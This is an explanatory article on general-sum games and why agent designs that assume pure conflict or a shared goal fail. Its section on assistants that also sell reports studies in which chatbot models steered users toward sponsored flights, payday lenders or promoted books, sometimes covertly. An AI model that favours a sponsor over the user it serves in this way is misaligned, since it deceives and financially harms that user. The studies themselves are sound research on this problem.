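# General-sum settings in AI agent design: agents and people whose interests partly agree and partly conflict

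## What general-sum settings are

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a general-sum setting is one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen, but at different prices. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a collision, but each would rather cross first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, classes virtually all human interactions as general-sum, since the members of a family or a workplace have goals that only partly overlap.

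Interactions between people and AI agents, software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, are general-sum too. A shop's chatbot tries to help the customer, but its owner put it there to sell something. A navigation app may send drivers past particular places to gather data. Azaria uses these examples in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* to argue that an agent must allow for a person whose utility differs from its own. Much agent design has instead assumed that the agent's and person's interests are either completely opposed or completely shared, and both assumptions let the designer leave the person's own wishes out of the calculation.

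### The narrow-road game

The economist Thomas Schelling described two trucks loaded with dynamite meeting on a road wide enough for one. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses this example to illustrate bargaining without explicit negotiation. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) built a computer game around a similar encounter, in which an autonomous agent controls one vehicle and a person controls the other.

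A single-choice version of their game serves as a running example. An agent and a human approach a one-lane stretch of road from opposite ends, and each decides whether to go or wait without knowing the other's decision. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Human goes | Human waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes** | −100, −100 | 30, 20 |
| **Agent waits** | 20, 30 | 0, 0 |

The driver who crosses first gets 30 and the one who gives way gets 20. If both wait, both get 0. If they crash, each loses 100.

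This is a game in the technical sense. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action. For a driver with only one move, it is "go" or "wait", but in a longer game it has to cover every situation that may arise. Each payoff is a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, all things considered. If a driver dislikes holding up strangers, the payoffs already include that dislike.

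A best response is the strategy that gives a party the most utility against a given choice by the other. If the human waits, the agent's best response is to go (30 rather than 0). If the human goes, the agent's best response is to wait (20 rather than −100). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each party's strategy is a best response to the others', so no party gains by changing its own alone. The two obvious equilibria on the narrow road are that the agent goes and the human waits, or the reverse.

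The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. Suppose the agent goes with probability p. The human's expected payoff is −100p + 30(1 − p) from going and 20p from waiting, and these are equal when p = 1/5. The payoffs are symmetric, so the human also goes with probability 1/5. Neither driver can do better by changing alone, but the result is poor. They crash in 1 case out of 25, both wait in 16 out of 25, and each has an expected payoff of only 4.

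A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the standstill to either orderly crossing is a Pareto improvement, but switching from one orderly crossing to the other is not, because one driver loses 10. Social welfare is the sum of the parties' utilities, which is 50 for each orderly crossing, 0 for the standstill and −200 for the crash. Both drivers want to avoid the crash and the standstill. They disagree only about who goes first, and neither the Pareto test nor the welfare sum can settle that.

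### Pure conflict, shared goals and the range between

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first appeared in 1960, tells one story with three sets of payoffs. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, out of contact, and each must choose whether to get off at the next station. To begin with, Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations, and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Holmes's payoff first, the table is:

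| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' utilities satisfy u₁ = −u₂ for every combination of strategies. No outcome is better for both men than another, so they have nothing to bargain about. Each does best to be unpredictable, and in the only equilibrium both choose by tossing a fair coin.

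Schelling then changes the prize. Both men now get a reward if they choose the same station, whichever it is.

| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here u₁ = u₂ in every cell, which makes the game fully cooperative, or a common-payoff game. The men can still fail to coordinate, because they cannot talk and each has to guess what the other will guess about him. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a simpler example in *Game Theory Course*, in which two players do well if they choose the same side, left or right, and badly if they do not.

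In the last version, both men again gain only by choosing the same station, but Holmes does better at one station and Moriarty at another. Like the two drivers, they need each other but want different things. Neither equation holds, so the game is general-sum.

Schelling also described a graph that can represent all of these games. Each outcome is a point, with one player's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The points lie on a downward-sloping line in a game of pure conflict and on an upward-sloping line in a game of shared interest. In a mixed game, a line between two points slopes down for at least one pair and up for at least one other. On the narrow road, the line from the standstill at (0, 0) to the crossing at (30, 20) slopes up, while the line from (20, 30) to (30, 20) slopes down.

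The lines have to be straight because players may have to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose three outcomes are worth (10, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 10) to two players. Both players prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the other two, which is worth only 5 to each on average. Their interests therefore partly agree, even though they rank the three outcomes in exactly opposite order.

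Pure common interest and pure conflict are both rare in practice. Schelling observed that partners in a shared venture have a conflict of interest if one can threaten to sabotage it unless paid, and that contestants have a common interest if one can offer the other compensation for yielding. Azaria finds it nearly impossible to name any real interaction between people that fits either extreme. Married couples argue, chess opponents usually both hope to enjoy the game, and even duellists may prefer to escape or give up. These examples concern whole encounters. The score of a chess game is still zero-sum, and the zero-sum model does no harm for a program that only has to win at chess.

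With more than two players, a zero-sum game need not be purely competitive. The University of British Columbia's *Game Theory intro*, a set of lecture slides, restricts pure competition to exactly two players, since three cannot all be exactly opposed. In a three-player game whose payoffs add up to zero, two players may well gain by joining forces against the third. An analyst can even turn any general-sum game into a zero-sum one by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs, but the original players still have the same reasons to cooperate.

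The term "general-sum" is also used in two senses. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the strict sense, which places no limits on the payoffs and so includes zero-sum and fully cooperative settings as special cases. Shapira and Azaria reserve the term for settings that are neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, and it has that narrower meaning here. "Mixed-motive" is a synonym for the narrower sense. "Nonzero-sum" is broader, because Schelling applied it to fully cooperative games as well as mixed ones.

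### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the other standard example of a general-sum game, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or defect by giving evidence.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0). The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, at 1 each, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement and would raise social welfare from 2 to 6. The players' interests partly agree, because both prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1), but they also conflict, because each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

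On the narrow road, there are two orderly ways for the drivers to cross. Either one holds once both drivers expect it, so the difficulty is settling on one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can see which outcome would be better for both, but that outcome does not hold even if they expect it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses slightly different payoffs and remarks that players in this position cannot trust suggestions of friendship.

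The two games are closely related. The Nobel Prize paper describes Chicken, which resembles the narrow road, using the example of two countries that must each decide whether to mobilise over a disputed territory. War is the worst outcome for both, and there are again two equilibria in which one side gives way and a third in which both randomise. Unlike two waiting drivers, two countries that both hold back do reasonably well. According to the paper, Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if a country would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of backing down alone.

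The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose each driver hates giving way so much that doing so is worth −110 instead of 20. Going is now the better choice whatever the other driver does, so both go and crash, though each would have got 0 if both had waited. An agent that misjudges this one payoff for a person also misjudges what kind of game it is in.

### Games with many steps

Real drivers do not make one blind choice. They creep forward, watch each other and change their minds. The usual model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. In the version that Du and colleagues set out, it has these parts:

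- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each party i, which together form a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N);
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the parties take joint action a in state s;
- a separate reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each party;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

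A strategy in such a game, called a policy, gives the probability of each action in each state. A party's utility is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …. The game is fully cooperative if R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N, and zero-sum if the rewards add up to zero for every state and joint action.

Shapira and Azaria's original road game has this form. Its state is the positions of the two vehicles on a two-row grid. The upper row is the road, and the lower row is a lay-by, where a vehicle can let the other pass but cannot advance. A vehicle gains 30 points for reaching the far side and loses 1 point for every step before it arrives. In a collision, each party loses 100 points and the game ends. While both vehicles are on their way, they lose the same amount at every step, so both want to be quick. They conflict over which of them pulls into the lower row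 and spends the extra steps there.

Du and colleagues add a partially observable version, in which each party sees only part of the state, like a driver approaching a blind bend. Most research on mixed-motive settings uses this version.

Separate reward functions also change what it means to solve a game. Agents Lab's *Multiagent Learning I*, another set of lecture slides, compares a game with a common reward to a problem for a single decision-maker, where the goal is to find the policies that earn the most. Once the rewards differ, it is no longer clear what the policies should maximise, and the slides list several rival answers, including Nash equilibrium, Pareto-optimality, social welfare and fairness.

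### Rescaling, and the word "cooperative"

Utilities have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its preferences, including its preferences among gambles. For example, multiplying the agent's payoffs on the narrow road by 10 and adding 5 changes the two orderly crossings to (305, 20) and (205, 30), the standstill to (5, 0) and the crash to (−995, −100). All best responses and equilibria stay the same.

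Two games can thus look different and be strategically identical. If we double Holmes's payoffs in the zero-sum table and add 3, the cells become (5, −1) and (1, 1). The payoffs no longer add up to a constant, but Holmes and Moriarty are as opposed as ever. The forum post *Zero sum is a misnomer* makes this point and proposes testing instead whether the payoffs lie on a downward-sloping straight line, since rescaling cannot change that. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive when any change of strategies that helps one player hurts the other. *A note on strictly competitive games* (2009) proves that, conversely, every such game is a rescaled zero-sum game, which apparently no one had proved before. The equations u₁ = −u₂ and u₁ = u₂ are best read as holding after a suitable rescaling.

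Rescaling does change social welfare, the sum of both parties' utilities. In the original units, both crossings add up to 50. After the rescaling, the crossing where the agent goes first adds up to 325 and the other to 235, so the sum now favours letting the agent go first. Adding up utilities makes sense only when there is some reason to think that a point means the same to both parties.

The term "cooperative game theory" also causes confusion, because "cooperative" here refers to binding agreements rather than shared interests. In a cooperative game, as Nash used the term, the players can communicate and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces what they agree. A non-cooperative game has no such umpire. Two suspects who can sign an enforceable contract to keep silent are therefore playing a cooperative game, even though their interests conflict. If Holmes and Moriarty are trying to meet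 without communicating, they have identical interests but are playing a non-cooperative game.

### Where the ideas came from

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and Forgó also credits him with founding work on coalitions and side payments. His book with Oskar Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, followed in 1944. Nash's equilibrium extended the concept beyond zero-sum games. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley introduced Markov games and proved that equilibria exist in the two-player zero-sum case, and that Fink extended the result to general-sum games with many players. Schelling insisted that a mixture of conflict and common interest is the normal case and that zero-sum games are a limiting case. He complained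 that English had the words "partners" and "opponents" but no good word for the relation in between, and he settled on calling these games "mixed-motive".

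## Working out which kind of setting an agent is in

A designer who assumes a game is zero-sum or fully cooperative needs only one utility function, because the person's utility then follows from the agent's. Azaria grants that this makes both kinds of game simpler to analyse, but dealings with people rarely fit either kind, as the married couple, the duellists and the shop's chatbot illustrate.

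In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) reach a similar view by counting games. If two players have two choices each, and all that matters is how each ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. The overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Yet many of the best-known successes of multi-agent research, such as programs for backgammon, chess, Go and two-player poker, were in games of pure conflict.

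Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of game they studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), around 10–15% of papers' multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords sort papers only roughly, and the count describes the field in 2020.

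According to Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, research on agents that work alongside people has concentrated on agents that cooperate with them, and its founding models of collaboration require everyone in the team to share an overarching goal. A self-driving car shares no such goal with the drivers and pedestrians it meets.

### When an inexact model is close enough

Interests rarely agree or conflict completely, but assuming that they do can still be reasonable, because every model leaves something out. The assumption matters only if the agent would choose a different action using the person's real utility, and the loss is then the difference in value between the two actions.

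A chess program that only has to win passes this test, because the opponent's enjoyment does not change which move is best. But if the same program runs in an app for beginners whose owner relies on subscriptions, a child who loses forty games in a row will probably delete the app. The owner and the child both prefer a close game to a one-sided one, so a program that only maximises its chance of winning serves neither of them.

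Designers can usually treat a coding assistant's setting as fully cooperative. When a programmer asks why a test fails, the programmer wants working code and the provider wants a satisfied customer, and it is hard to think of an answer that would help one at the other's expense. Such an answer is easier to imagine when the programmer asks which cloud service to use and the provider sells one, and easier still when the provider charges by the length of the assistant's output. A designer will therefore learn more by classifying the assistant's decisions one at a time than by labeling the whole product.

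### A procedure

For any one decision, the designer can proceed as follows:

1. List the outcomes that the agent's choice could lead to, including the one in which the person walks away.
2. Rank the outcomes for each party. One of the parties is whoever gave the agent its objective.
3. Look for two outcomes that both parties rank the same way. If there are any, the game is not zero-sum.
4. Look for two outcomes that the parties rank oppositely. If there are any, the game is not fully cooperative.
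5. Put numbers on the outcomes and estimate how strongly the parties' utilities correlate.

*Automated Agents for Human Persuasion* (Azaria, 2012) describes a traffic system that suits this procedure. The system and the drivers both aim for fast journeys, but the system may also aim to collect more in tolls, which drivers would rather not pay. Suppose such a system can recommend four routes. The driver values each minute saved at $0.50. The operator receives the toll and values each minute saved at $0.25, because fast journeys keep drivers using the service. Both utilities are in dollars, relative to the slowest route.

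| Route | Minutes | Toll | Driver's utility | Operator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | 32 | $0 | 14 | 7 |
| Ring road | 28 | $4 | 12 | 12 |
| Tunnel | 20 | $10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coast road | 60 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

The tunnel, for instance, saves 40 minutes over the coast road. The driver gains $20 from the time saved but pays a $10 toll, and the operator gains $10 from the time saved and collects the toll.

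Both parties prefer the tunnel to the coast road, so the game is not zero-sum. The driver prefers the town centre to the tunnel and the operator prefers the reverse, so it is not fully cooperative either.

The correlation coefficient between two parties' utilities is −1 in a zero-sum game and +1 in a fully cooperative one, and rescaling either party's utilities does not affect it. For the driver and the operator, it is 0.58 over all four routes, but nearly all of this agreement comes from the coast road, which both reject. Without that route, the correlation is −0.99.

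No sensible adviser would recommend the coast road, so the remaining choice is close to pure conflict. The estimate should cover only realistic outcomes and give more weight to the likelier ones. This can also reveal common interest. If drivers who feel cheated might delete the app, and the operator would then lose their custom, the estimate should include that outcome, which both parties rank low. Azaria suggests that an agent can be more generous when the correlation is high, so a careless list of outcomes could cause the agent to behave wrongly as well as mislabel the setting.

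The answer also depends on the person. A driver who is late for a flight might value a minute at $2. The four routes, in the order of the table, are then worth 56, 60, 70 and 0 to this driver, who ranks them exactly as the operator does, so recommending the tunnel is good advice. For another driver, the same recommendation may serve only the operator's interests. The operator cannot tell which is the case without some idea of what each driver's time is worth.

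A pair of outcomes found in step 3 or 4 is enough to show agreement or disagreement, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out, because the parties' rankings of outcomes don't show how they compare gambles. Parties who rank every outcome oppositely may still agree about a gamble, as in the earlier example of (10, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 10). Parties who rank every outcome the same way may also disagree about one. Suppose three outcomes are worth (0, 0), (1, 9) and (10, 10). Both parties rank them in the same order, and a coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 5 to each. The first party would prefer the toss to the middle outcome, which is worth only 1 to it, but the second would prefer the middle outcome, which is worth 9 to it.

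### Assistance games

Some research deliberately assumes full cooperation. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a Markov game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

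Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a person's reward function from behaviour, but assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. The assistance game drops this assumption, which gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

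A human with θ = 0.52 very slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if a robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely and then sees the human make two paperclips, it will estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth only 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that the human has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 at the start and gains 3.2 later. The teaching and the learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them.

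The assumption also makes planning easier. In a general cooperative game with private information, each party may have to reason about everything the other has seen, but in an assistance game the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair's best joint plan can be found by solving a problem for a single decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and value of θ. The robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ.

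Early experiments had about ten possible goals at most. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raises the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from a reward shared by the human and the robot.

Adding a second user is enough to make the assumption false. Suppose the office robot serves Ann, with θ = 0.6, and Ben, with θ = 0.4, and maximises the sum of their utilities. If both report honestly, it makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 to each user. Ann would get 54 from 90 paperclips, so she claims that her θ is 0.8. The robot believes her and makes 90 paperclips. Ben's utility falls to 36, and the true total falls from 100 to 90.

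Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, so people may have reason to misrepresent what they want. In one of their games, the humans have to show their preferences by acting on them before the robot acts. Ann lost nothing by lying, but a person who feigns a preference in this game has to live with the inferior choice. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this discourages exaggeration.

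The other difficulty is that the provider may want something different from what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their problem with the economic problem of motivating an employee who has their own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from the machine's lack of information, since designers who could specify the right reward function could program it in. That holds for a designer who wants only what the user wants, but a company that earns money from advertising may know what the user wants and still give the assistant another aim. Dafoe and colleagues describe successful alignment as pure common interest between a human and a machine, but a commercial assistant could be aligned with either its user or its provider, and aligning it with one does not align it with the other.

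### Assistants that also sell

Advertising has made this an everyday problem. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of such a business, includes both shared and conflicting interests. A more capable assistant better understands what the user needs, which helps the user and makes the advertising more valuable. But a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well.

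Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what the language models behind chatbots do when a user's interests conflict with a company's. They had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model chose between two, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much. The user and the company presumably both prefer either booking to none, but they rank the two flights in opposite order.

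Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Users whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer users. In a separate test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the instructions promoted payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended these lenders, while every other model did so more than 60% of the time.

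These rates may reflect obedience more than any leaning towards the company. Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission and estimated how much each affected the recommendation. Most models responded to what the price meant for the user, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. A model weighing the company's profit should respond to the commission, although one that already recommends the sponsored flight almost every time has little room to do so. Obedience doesn't fully explain these rates either. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models shifted towards the cheaper flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored one more than 90% of the time.

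Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The measurements were sensitive to errors in grading. In a first attempt, the grading program ran out of room to reply, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. The payday-loan result was more reliable. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and Maier and colleagues think that only the models' safety training can prevent this.

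Neither experiment involved real customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored".

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
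| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices. Placing sponsored books first had little effect in either interface, so the influence came from the conversation.

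How much this hurt the readers is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Readers could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the others. After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and 1.2 points in the search condition. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people towards a seller's choice. The harm to buyers could be larger in a real shop, where sponsors pay to promote the products they most want to sell.

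In all three studies, the sponsor's wishes are in the instructions of the model that talks to the user. OpenAI describes a different arrangement for ChatGPT, in which a separate system reads the conversation and selects the adverts (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The company also says that advertising does not influence the answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the separation holds, the answer can stay close to fully cooperative even though the advert beside it is general-sum.

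In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which businesses sponsor and people can talk to after clicking on an advert. Someone might ask ChatGPT about running shoes, then click through to a shoe company's agent in the same app. That agent represents the seller, so a design that assumes the agent and the user share a reward is wrong for the second conversation, even if it suits the first.

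## Why methods built for the two extremes fail in between

An agent in a two-player zero-sum game can compute a strategy that is safe against every opponent, and the parties in a fully cooperative game never disagree about which outcome is best. Many methods for building agents depend on one of these properties. They fail in the narrow-road example, where the safe strategy is a poor one and the drivers disagree about who should cross first.

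### What a zero-sum game guarantees

A player who has to announce a move first in rock-paper-scissors will lose. But a player who only has to announce probabilities can give each move a probability of 1/3, and the opponent then gains nothing from the announcement. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses this example to introduce the minimax theorem. Let A be a table of payoffs to the row player, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose rows and columns. The row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the sum of the table's entries weighted by how likely each one is. The theorem is that

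max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The row player commits to x first on the left side, the column player commits to y first on the right side, and in each case the other player responds. Both sides equal v, called the value of the game, so neither player does worse by committing first.

The row player can find the best x by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. Here the quantity is v, which must not exceed the expected payoff of x against any single column. Computers can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

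Three useful facts follow:

- Every equilibrium of the game gives a player the same payoff.
- Equilibria are interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y).
- The strategy x earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does. The calculation uses only the row player's payoffs, so this floor holds whatever the opponent wants.

These facts explain why self-play, training an agent against copies of itself, works so well in chess, Go and two-player poker. Self-play leads an agent towards one half of some equilibrium. A human opponent may be playing half of a different equilibrium, but this does no harm because equilibria in these games are interchangeable. Even if the opponent isn't playing an equilibrium strategy at all, the agent keeps its guaranteed minimum expected payoff.

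Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent picks a branch of a game where it expects to get 3, the most a competent opponent would allow. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7.

### What a shared goal guarantees

In a fully cooperative game, all parties share the same payoff, so nobody has a reason to bluff or bargain. Any joint plan that maximises that payoff is an equilibrium, because no party can gain by departing from it.

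The remaining difficulty is coordination. Even here, equilibria are not interchangeable, since Holmes and Moriarty fail to meet if each follows his half of a different plan. A partner's mistakes can also lower both players' payoffs. In the cooperative version of Carroll and colleagues' example, the agent picks a branch that contains a payoff of 8, expecting the human to choose that payoff. But the human chooses wrongly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

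Agents that train together may also settle on conventions that no outsider could guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable.

### Both assumptions on the narrow road

Suppose a designer treats the human driver as an adversary who only wants to reduce the agent's payoff. If the agent goes with probability q, it expects 20 − 120q when the human goes and 30q when the human waits. The agent maximizes the smaller of these by making them equal, at q = 2/15, and then expects 4 whatever the human does.

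A guarantee of 4 is poor when the two orderly crossings would give the agent 20 and 30. The real human wants to get across, not to hurt the agent. Against an agent that goes 2 times in 15, the human averages about 12.7 by going and about 2.7 by waiting, so a human who has learned the agent's habits will go. If the agent waited for this human, it would get 20 and the human would get 30. The precaution lowers the agent's average payoff by 16 points and the human's by about 17, and it causes a crash in 2 of every 15 meetings.

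If the designer instead assumes that the human shares the agent's utility, the best outcome in the table is for the agent to go and the human to wait, at 30. No other outcome ties with it, so there seems to be no coordination problem. The agent goes, expecting the human to wait. A human who reasons the same way about the agent also goes, and they crash, getting −100 each. With a cautious human, the agent gets 30 every time, so a designer who tested it only with cautious drivers could easily miss the error.

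Knowing the correct payoffs doesn't settle what an agent should do either. The narrow road game has three equilibria, worth (30, 20), (20, 30) and (4, 4), and they are not interchangeable. If the agent plays "go" from the equilibrium where it crosses first, and the human plays "go" from the one where the human crosses first, they crash. Each driver would rather cross first, so choosing an equilibrium is partly a matter of bargaining.

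### Why equilibria are hard to find

The equilibria of the narrow road game are easy to find by hand. In large games, finding equilibria is much harder when the payoffs are not zero-sum than when they are.

Nash proved that every game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is hard. The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete. That label applies to yes-or-no questions, and asking whether an equilibrium exists is too easy because the answer is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding an equilibrium is instead complete for PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same combinatorial reason that equilibria do.

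PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into finding an end in a certain kind of maze, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any of them. Each room in the maze has at most one entrance and one exit, all corridors are one-way, and the walk starts in a room that has an exit but no entrance. The walker can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need another entrance, so the walk must end in a dead end. But a short computer program can describe a maze with more rooms than anyone could ever visit, and knowing that a dead end exists does little to help find it.

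Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in games with four or more players, and others soon extended the result to three. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts these results and then shows that the problem is hard even with two players, although it is easy in two-player zero-sum games. Roughgarden presents evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even an approximate equilibrium of a general two-player game.

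Computational hardness matters for prediction as well as for planning. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that anyone who draws economic conclusions from the existence of equilibria should also consider how hard they are to find. An agent that expects people to play an equilibrium in a complicated game assumes they have solved a problem that a computer may be unable to solve.

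### Shared signals and learning from regret

The drivers can do much better with a traffic light. If a fair coin decides who goes first and both drivers see the result, each crosses first half the time and gets 25 on average. Without a signal, two drivers who randomise independently with the same probability average at most about 4.2 each.

Nobody has to enforce the signal. A driver whom the coin tells to go knows that the other will wait, so going is worth 30 and waiting 0. A driver whom it tells to wait knows that the other will go, so waiting is worth 20 and going −100. The game theorist Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Formally, it is a probability π(a₁, a₂) for each pair of actions such that, for every recommended action a₁ and alternative b₁,

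Σ π(a₁, a₂) · [u₁(a₁, a₂) − u₁(b₁, a₂)] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the other party's actions a₂, and the same condition holds for the other party. These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium quickly even when a Nash equilibrium is out of reach.

On a road without a traffic light, drivers' history of past meetings can partly replace the light. A party's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the others' actual moves, and what it did earn. A learning method is "no-regret" if the average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the others do. One simple example, hedge, tracks what each action would have earned on average so far and plays the better ones more often.

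Suppose the human has gone in a fraction h of past meetings. The agent would have earned 30 − 130h per meeting by always going and 20h by always waiting. The larger of these is never below 4, the adversarial floor, so a no-regret agent earns at least that much per meeting in the long run. It earns much more against most people, about 30 against a human who always waits and about 20 against one who always goes.

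If every party learns in this way, their play may never settle down. But Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) explain in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* that the average of their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. "Coarse" means that each party must decide whether to obey the signal before seeing it, which is a weaker condition than Aumann's. When each party has only two actions, as on the narrow road, the two conditions are equivalent.

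This guarantee is useful, but it allows very different outcomes. The coin toss at (25, 25) satisfies it, as do the agent always crossing first at (30, 20) and both drivers mixing independently at (4, 4). No-regret learning doesn't determine which of these outcomes the drivers will reach.

### Three or more players

The minimax theorem covers two players. Suppose three players share 12 points, and each chooses one of the other two. If two choose each other, they get 6 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise everyone gets 4. The total is always 12, but any two players can gain by pairing up, so each possible pair has a common interest. There are three possible pairs, and a player who expects the wrong one may be left out. No strategy guarantees any player more than 0, because the other two can always choose each other.

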